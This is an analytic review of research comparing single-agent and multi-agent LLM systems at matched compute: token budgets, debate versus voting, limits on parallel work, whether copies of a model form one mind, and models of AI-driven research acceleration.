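Answering a multi-hop question requires finding several facts in sequence, such as a film's director, the director's spouse, and the spouse's birthplace. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested four models on two sets of such questions. They gave one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. In their main team design, a planner divides the question into steps, agents carry out the steps in order, and another agent gives the final answer.

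| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Best of the five team designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% |

Teams did better than a single agent only with a budget of 100 tokens, which cut the reasoning off before it became useful. With 500 tokens or more, the single agent matched or slightly beat even the best of the five team designs, although choosing the best design after seeing the results favours the teams. By 10,000 tokens, the difference between the single agent and the best team design was negligible.

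Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that one agent has in its context, and *M* a message written from *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can leave out something useful, but it can't contain more information about the answer than its writer had. An agent that makes perfect use of the whole context can therefore do at least as well as one that receives only messages.

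Real models don't use their contexts perfectly, so Tran and Kiela tested the effect of corrupting Qwen3's reasoning before it gave its answer. When they replaced 30% of the reasoning with random tokens, one agent still did better than the sequential team, but when they replaced 70%, the team was clearly ahead. Deleting text or adding irrelevant sentences did not give the team a clear lead. Dividing the work may therefore help when a single line of reasoning contains a lot of misleading material.

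The two approaches also failed on partly different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 33% of one question set correctly and the sequential team 29%, but at least one of them was right on 39%. A checker could have used that difference by picking the right answer when only one of them had it, though two runs of the single agent would probably also have answered more questions correctly between them than one run.

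### What counts as an equal budget

Two systems with the same token limit can use different numbers of tokens. On one of Tran and Kiela's question sets, with 10,000 thinking tokens allowed, a single Qwen3 agent used 1,307 on average and answered 26.3% of the questions correctly. A team of agents with different roles used 4,850 and answered 27.1% correctly. The single agent did nearly as well with about a quarter of the tokens. Because it stopped early, the test doesn't show how well it would have done if it had used the rest of its allowance, for instance to make more attempts and take a vote on the answer.

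Even the limit was unreliable with Gemini, because Google treats the thinking budget as a guide. With a budget of 100 tokens on the harder question set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's token count was 84 for the single agent and 320 for the sequential team. The two Gemini models account for about 86% of the sequential team's average lead at that budget. The lead was only about two percentage points with the two open models, whose limits were strict. Much of the teams' one clear advantage may therefore have come from extra thinking.

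Gemini's reported token counts don't always match the length of its visible reasoning. At a limit of 1,000 tokens, the reported count for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 637 for one agent and 599 for the team, but the team's visible reasoning was about twice as long, at 505 words compared with 248. Which system appears to have had the larger budget therefore depends on whether researchers use the reported count or measure the text.

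A budget of thinking tokens also doesn't count what agents read. When five agents debate, each must read the other four's answers in every later round. Kim and colleagues limited steps instead, but their measure of coordination overhead still ranged from 58% for independent teams to 515% for hybrid ones. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* gives all the agents in a system one shared allowance of output tokens per conversation. No single measure is enough, because tokens from different models have different prices, and a team that works in parallel can finish sooner at the same cost.

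### Coordination, extra samples and longer thinking

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a procedure for such comparisons. It separates three ways to spend more on a question:

- More samples: the model answers several times independently, and a fixed rule such as a vote combines the answers.
- More thinking: one agent continues a single line of reasoning.
- More agents: at least one call to the model reads what another line of reasoning has produced.

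Only the last involves coordination. PACE records six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples and tool uses. It sorts comparisons by the baseline the team had to beat, which can be a single answer, several samples, a system with a matched budget, or a curve of accuracy against cost.

Researchers using PACE choose in advance which resources to match between the team and the baseline, though the amounts need not be exactly equal. They can claim that coordination helped if the team beats a baseline that used at least as much of those resources. They can rule out a gain if a baseline did at least as well as the team while using no more of them.

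The first condition can require a lot of samples. For *K* agents that debate for *T* rounds and each read the others' latest answers, the number of independent samples with the same total tokens is

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K* × (*K* − 1) × *r*

where *r* is the share of a single sample's tokens that belongs to the answer and not the prompt. With five agents, three rounds and *r* = 0.2, a fair comparison takes 23 samples. Comparing the debate with a vote over five would leave it with more than four times the tokens.

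Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates the effect of extra samples from the effect of debate in an experiment by Choi and colleagues. Averaged over 14 pairs of models and tests, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated for two rounds were right 71.5% of the time, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a vote over the same agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. From the unrounded figures, extra samples raised accuracy by 7.6 points and the debate then lowered it by 3.1. The vote used fewer resources than the debate by design, so its higher accuracy rules out a gain from coordination.

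A simple model shows how debate can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. Accuracy then moves towards *a*/(*a* + *b*), wherever it started. If *a* = 0.18 and *b* = 0.22, this level is 45%, so debate raises accuracy that starts below 45% and lowers accuracy that starts above it. That would produce a threshold like Kim and colleagues', though theirs may have other causes.

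Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions. Five copies that debated for three rounds were right 56.7% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a vote over 16 samples that used almost 30% fewer tokens. That difference could be chance. However, the debaters all agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. The test provides no useful estimate of the effect of longer thinking, because the model has no thinking mode and its "longer" answers used slightly fewer tokens than its ordinary ones. Tran and Kiela's results remain the main evidence on longer thinking.

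Messages between agents can't add information about the answer when every agent receives the same prompt, but they can when each agent has different evidence. A second test therefore gave five agents different clues. Debate raised accuracy to 18.2%, compared with 1.0% for a vote over 30 answers produced without communication on nearly the same computing budget. But guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, and one agent with all the clues scored 92.5% using about a thirtieth of the tokens. Mythos 5 groups did far better on Anthropic's similar hidden-profile task, so the poor result here is probably due more to the small model than to a general weakness of teams.

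### Why earlier studies disagree

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies with 516 team configurations and traced much of their disagreement to the choice of baseline. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of these no longer showed a lead when the baseline was allowed several samples. In one study, the teams trailed a single answer by an average of 0.7 points and a vote over five answers by 4.1 points.

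| What the teams had to beat | Teams' average difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | −3.2 points |
| Several samples | −5.1 points |
| A system with a matched budget | −1.2 points |

The rows come from different sets of studies, so the smaller loss in the last row doesn't show that matching budgets helps teams. In all eight studies with sampled or matched baselines, teams did worse than the baseline on average. In the ninth, which compared systems at roughly similar cost, teams were 2.0 points ahead, but that study contributed only two configurations.

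The choice of baseline explains only some of the results that favor teams. Others came from tests that kept reasoning very short, as in Tran and Kiela's 100-token condition, or that gave the team tools the single agent lacked. In one test with unequal tools, the team scored 96.5% and the single agent 57.0%. The type of task also matters, because agents can look up several documents at once but often can't carry out the steps of a plan in parallel.

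The average loss is less certain than a sample of 516 configurations might suggest, because one study supplied 180 of them and six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of claims about teams. For a test on which the baseline scores 50%, the statistical model predicts that a team in a new study would score between 13 points lower and 3 points higher. Some teams may therefore be useful, but this range does not support the assumption that adding agents usually helps.

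### Tasks without a comparison at equal cost

The tasks in these experiments have known answers or automatic tests, and an agent can finish each in a single session, so none involves research that lasts for days. Tran and Kiela's questions involve only text, and PACE leaves agents that use tools in parallel or run code in separate environments for future work. Most teams were small groups of copies of one model, though using different base models can make agents' errors less similar. The models also predate those trained to direct other agents.

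The argument from the data processing inequality weakens when a task runs for several days. A single agent's context eventually fills up, and the agent has to continue from a summary of its own earlier work. The summary loses information, much like messages between agents do, as in the chains of notes where each agent inherited only 300 characters. A team can keep several full contexts open at once, which might make up for what it loses between them, but Kim and colleagues' step-limited experiments and Tran and Kiela's token-limited ones don't test this.

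For very large populations, one agent with the same budget is not a practical alternative. It would take one agent about a century to write as much as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents did. A more useful comparison would give groups of the same size the same time, tokens and checker, and let the copies communicate in only half of the groups. Anthropic's search for security flaws came close to this, but its swarm and its independent agents differed in how freely they could choose where to look. An experiment on long research would also need several runs with communication and several without, because a single breakthrough could easily be luck.

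## Whether a population of copies is one mind with more computing power

Comparisons at equal computing power treat a population of copies as one way to use that power. A sceptic can argue that the population is nothing more than this, because the copies share all their weights and exchange only text. On this view, they are parts of one large computation, much as processors are parts of one computer.

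### What one copy working alone could reproduce

The reduction claim is that copies that share the same weights and exchange text form one distributed computation, so their number adds nothing beyond the total computing they use.

The first part is easy to accept, because a message only moves text from one context into another. Anyone with the weights, the starting contexts, the random draws, the message timing and any tool outputs could calculate everything the population writes.

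One test of the second part is whether a single copy, working in sequence, could do everything the population does. Suppose ten copies work for an hour. A single copy could do the first one's work until it needs a message from another, save its context to a file, clear the context and start on the second one's work. With the same random draws, it would write exactly the same text but take ten hours.

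This works only if the copy can clear its context and load saved ones. If it had to keep everything in one context, the text might not fit, and each line of work would influence the others. The task must also allow for the delay. Copies defending a network against a live attack, for example, can't take turns over ten hours.

Even where the test succeeds, it does not show that the ten copies were one mind. The single copy keeps ten contexts separate, so it runs the same population more slowly. The same hardware could also run ten models with different weights by loading each set in turn, so the test cannot show whether sharing weights makes copies into one mind.

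The same reasoning would apply to people. If a computer could simulate a brain, it could simulate everyone in a city, one person at a time. The city would then be one computation too, yet nobody counts its inhabitants as one mind. A defender of the reduction claim can reasonably answer that people's brains differ while copies' weights do not. But that is a different argument, which depends on how similar the copies are, and similarity is a matter of degree.

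### What total computing leaves out

The second part of the claim also fails, because the way a population divides its tokens among contexts affects what it achieves. Suppose a copy has a 0.7 probability of adopting a wrong approach early on and never abandoning it. If it works ten times as long in the same context, it still fails 70% of the time. If ten copies choose their approaches independently, all ten fail only 2.8% of the time. The same is true of ten attempts by one copy that clears its context before each new attempt, so the benefit comes from separate contexts rather than from having ten copies at once.

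The same problem occurs in real systems. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a mathematics test. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a system that worked in phases solved 78%. The phased system looked for alternatives to its current line of reasoning and had a team check each promising answer, whereas a naive system stuck to one line. Some of the gain could come from extra computing. But on another test, ProgramLab, a better team structure added up to 13 points with the same ten agents.

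Clement Pang, who builds software for directing many agents, described a similar effect at an event covered in *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026). He said that agents that reviewed code without seeing the discussion behind it regularly spotted an option the original agent had never considered. This is a practitioner's observation, not an experiment, but it fits the idea that a fresh context can help.

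Agents can also achieve more by communicating. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents without fixed roles shared a directory of files while they worked on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems. A team matched the success rate of about four times as many independent agents, and larger teams had a greater advantage. Teams could also reliably solve a task that no single agent could. In another task, four communicating agents compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best human solution.

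Park and colleagues found that independent agents could do better than agents that shared their work when computing power was scarce or when there was no clear measure of progress. Sharing helps most when agents can tell that one of them has made a breakthrough. These results contradict the idea that only total computing power matters, but one copy could still imitate the team by taking each agent's turn and using the same directory.

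One copy could not match the population's speed. It would have needed about a century to do OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, and if a problem takes one copy a century, that copy cannot solve it for anyone with a deadline.

Copies can also specialise through experience. A copy that has spent a week on a database has notes and test results that a copy working on the interface lacks. A single copy could load both sets of notes, up to the limit of its context window. If developers also trained each copy on its own work, the copies' weights would diverge and they would gradually become different models.

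Different experience does not automatically make a group better. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights*, compared forecasts from five agents with different roles and information against those from five identical agents. The diverse group won on 9 of 14 nights, but a result at least that good would occur 21% of the time if each night were a coin toss. Its average squared error was also lower, at 0.0225 against 0.0275. However, Jozefiak had set one base rate wrong by a factor of 15, and although the agents did reason differently, neither group beat a constant forecast.

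Finally, a population's size can change what it decides. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, points out that in the naming game, populations of the same model can reach opposite outcomes only because one is larger. One therefore cannot predict the group's choice from the choice of a single copy.

### Counting by weights, by context or by errors

Whether a population is one mind depends partly on what makes a mind separate. For 10,000 copies of one model, three plausible rules give very different counts:

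| What makes a mind separate | Minds in 10,000 copies | Problem for measuring inventiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 1 | Ignores differences in what copies have read and done |
| Its context | 10,000 | Counts copies that make the same attempt as separate |
| Independence of its errors | About 2 for averaging and 190 for the best attempt, if ρ = 0.5 | Changes with the task |

Counting minds by their weights also exaggerates the difference between models. A copy with slightly changed weights would count as a second mind, even if it made almost the same mistakes as the original. The nine judges from different model families had nine sets of weights but were worth only 2.18 independent votes.

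Counting by context helps a developer work out how many tasks can proceed at once and which copy knows about a particular mistake. But if the software always picks the most probable token, two copies with the same context write practically the same text, so the second adds almost nothing to a search.

For invention, the most useful way to count the members of a group is by how independent their errors are, because this measures how often one member can succeed where another fails. People are not fully independent by this standard either. In Kohli's experiment, ten human labellers were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes. They were still ten people, so the figure measures what a group can contribute to a task rather than how many minds it contains.

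There may even be several perspectives within one context. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes a "society of thought" inside reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write internal debates between viewpoints that question and correct one another. Training that rewarded only accuracy made this behaviour more common, and deliberately encouraging it improved results on hard problems. This is good evidence that internal debate helps a model. But the model writes each viewpoint with the debate so far in context, so an early mistake can influence all of them, and their errors may not be independent.

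### Limits on parallel work

Even fully independent minds cannot always divide a job. By Amdahl's law, if half the work has to happen in order, no number of copies can finish more than twice as fast as one.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this law predicts the speed of AI teams. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, after a preprint in March. In the preprint's experiments, one to five identical agents wrote a mathematics library, analysed data or produced a drawing in code. Each job had 20 parts, of which 18 were independent in the most parallel version and 16 depended on one another in the most sequential version.

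When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, the most parallel jobs sped up the most and highly sequential ones barely sped up, as expected. For the most parallel jobs, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 1.8 times with two agents and 3.6 times with five. The typical speed-up was 2.19 times. Overall, speed-ups were significantly below the limits, although teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to them.

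Teams that divided the work themselves did much worse:

| Median result | Parts assigned in advance | Agents choose their own parts |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical self-organised team was slower than a single agent. Its members overwrote one another's files, started parts before the parts they depended on existed, and spent whole rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. Their one advantage was that a fast agent could take over work from a slow one. Teams also used more tokens than single agents. On highly sequential jobs with parts assigned in advance, they used an average of 5.83 times as many and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

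These teams had at most five members, so a well-designed system with thousands might behave differently. The results still show why its design matters. If every agent can message every other, 10,000 agents have about 50 million possible channels, compared with 10,000 if each reports to one coordinator.

The longest chain of dependent steps also limits how much faster a swarm can finish a task. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates tasks as networks in which a step can start only after the steps it depends on are complete. If such a task has 1,000 equally long steps and its longest chain has 100, no swarm can finish it more than ten times as fast as one agent. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems are inherently sequential, including the simulation of certain physical systems, where each state depends on the one before.

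But a larger population can also take on a larger job. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Gustafson's law as the counterpoint to Amdahl's. Suppose 100 copies work for an hour, spending 5% of it on sequential steps and the rest on work they share perfectly. They do as much as one copy could do in about 95 hours. Amdahl's law would give the same 100 copies a speed-up of only about 17 on a fixed job with 5% sequential work. Gustafson's law is the better fit for testing many possible drugs or proof strategies, because the population can always add more candidates, while Amdahl's fits finishing one particular proof, because the job is fixed.

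### A million copies or one mind a million times faster

Economists who model research often use a rule that covers duplication and coordination together. They assume that *N* researchers supply

effective effort = *N*^λ

where λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their effective effort. Lower values mean that additional researchers contribute less, because they repeat one another's work or get in each other's way.

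| λ | Effective effort of a million copies | Gain from doubling their number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 250 | 32% |
| 0.55 | about 2,000 | 46% |
| 0.7 | about 16,000 | 62% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

One mind that ran a million times faster would supply a million times the effort of an ordinary one, whatever λ is, because it would not duplicate anyone else's work. At λ = 0.4, a million copies supply about a 4,000th of that, and making every copy ten times as fast would help as much as having 316 times as many copies. Describing the population as one mind with more computing power would therefore greatly overstate what it can do if the extra power meant extra speed.

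But developers can't always choose the fast mind. Today's chips produce far more text in total when they serve many contexts at once, and they can't concentrate all that output in one stream. A very fast mind would also have to wait for laboratory experiments and training runs, and it could still spend its time on a wrong approach.

A single value of λ is also unlikely to hold for every population size. At λ = 0.4, a thousand researchers do 2.5 times as much as a hundred, which is plausible. But the same value implies that a thousand researchers do only 16 times as much as one, which seems far too low for a field with many separate problems. Extending the rule to a million copies is even riskier, because most of what is known about λ comes from human teams.

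The rule also puts no upper limit on effective effort. With λ = 0.4, going from a million copies to a billion raises effective effort from about 250 to 4,000. Under Amdahl's law, if 1% of the work must be done sequentially, both populations are about 100 times as fast as one copy. Forecasts of how AI will speed up research depend heavily on which of the two is closer to the truth.

### How much copies could speed up AI research

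Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI progress could become very rapid. The computing power needed to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and soon many millions. Once AI can do all of AI research, those copies could find improvements that let the same chips run more copies. Progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

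Forethought illustrates this with a model in which one AI writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many as the last. Since the number of AIs doubles each time, the doublings come faster and faster, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. The example assumes that twice as many AIs write twice as many useful papers. Applying the λ rule changes the outcome:

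| Doubling of efficiency | Papers needed | Months if λ = 1 | Months if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Third | 4.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Fourth | 6.75 | 0.8 | 2.9 |

In this example, progress accelerates only if λ is above about 0.58. This does not refute Forethought's conclusion, which is based on historical data rather than on these illustrative numbers. In image recognition, each doubling of cumulative research was associated with about 1.4 doublings of efficiency (range 0.8 to 2.4), and any value above 1 implies acceleration. Such data already reflect the λ of human researchers, who also duplicate work. The forecast would be too optimistic if copies duplicate one another's work more than people do, or if λ falls as the population grows far beyond its historical size. Forethought acknowledges that its projected growth curves leave out this "stepping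 on toes" effect.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, argues that standard models omit a separate limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once. Unlike a second factory, which doubles output, a second identical research paper adds no value. The limit at any given time depends on the available tools, including systems for coordinating agents. Trammell calls these tools parallelisation technology. If they can support 10,000 researchers, going from 1,000 to 10,000 copies speeds up research, but going from 10,000 to a million does not.

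Trammell's model has three possible outcomes. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the type of explosion Forethought describes occurs. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, the explosion is slower. If it improves only just fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

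Trammell expects copies to be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share complete records. Their similarity is a drawback, though, since a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell thinks further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, but that they are much less varied today. The argument identifies variety among AIs as a factor that hardly anyone has measured, but it doesn't predict that an explosion will fail to happen.

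Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is more sceptical, arguing that extra agents mainly let people solve many problems sooner and help much less with harder problems. In experiments so far, gains on hard problems often shrink quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. Naam also reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If tokens measured effort and experiments measured research output, λ would be about 0.1. Neither assumption is safe, because chip supply limits the number of experiments and researchers may have used the tokens to design better ones.

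The distinction between speed and intelligence is useful for a problem that one copy would eventually solve, but it is less clear when copies build on one another's discoveries. In Park and colleagues' work, teams solved a task that single agents could not, and the teams' advantage grew with their size. This is evidence against a general rule that adding agents adds only speed. But the teams' largest gains came on tasks with clear feedback, and Naam is most doubtful about repeated conceptual breakthroughs. Naam accepts that the data are limited and that better ways of dividing problems could change the conclusion.

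Evans and colleagues see numbers and organisation as the main route to greater intelligence. In a *Science* essay, they argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of society rather than better individual brains. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they helped to run. Agents can now copy themselves, give the copies different subtasks and recombine the results, so Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow like a city. They want developers to design institutions for agents, with defined roles, structured disagreement and some agents that check others.

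This is close to the collective brain theory, and it explains why organisation can matter as much as total computing power. But Evans and colleagues attribute intelligence to the interaction of distinctive perspectives, which copies of one model don't automatically have. A city of near-identical people would still benefit from dividing its labour, but it would produce fewer new ideas than an ordinary city.

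The network scientist Petter Holme replied to the essay in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. Holme objects that groups can also make their members stupider, and that diminishing returns in academic science suggest collective intelligence does not scale well. Holme suggests that human knowledge may have come from a past surplus of collective intelligence that has since run out, in which case agents trained on that knowledge would get little further than people. Holme doesn't claim to know whether this is true, but thinks researchers should find out before relying on analogies with human society. Holme also warns against trusting promises from people with vested interests, and the essay's three authors all work for Google.

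The mathematical results since Holme wrote in March 2026 are strong evidence that AI can go beyond existing human knowledge, at least where a checker is available. They do not show that interaction between copies was responsible, so the objection to arguing from human societies still applies.

An experiment could settle more of this than further analogies. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for such tests. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time. If each doubling of the group produced about 32% more progress, λ would be 0.4. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show whether that software changes the point at which extra agents stop helping. Researchers would also have to account for the problem getting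 harder as the easy improvements run out, or they would mistake that difficulty for a limit on working in parallel.
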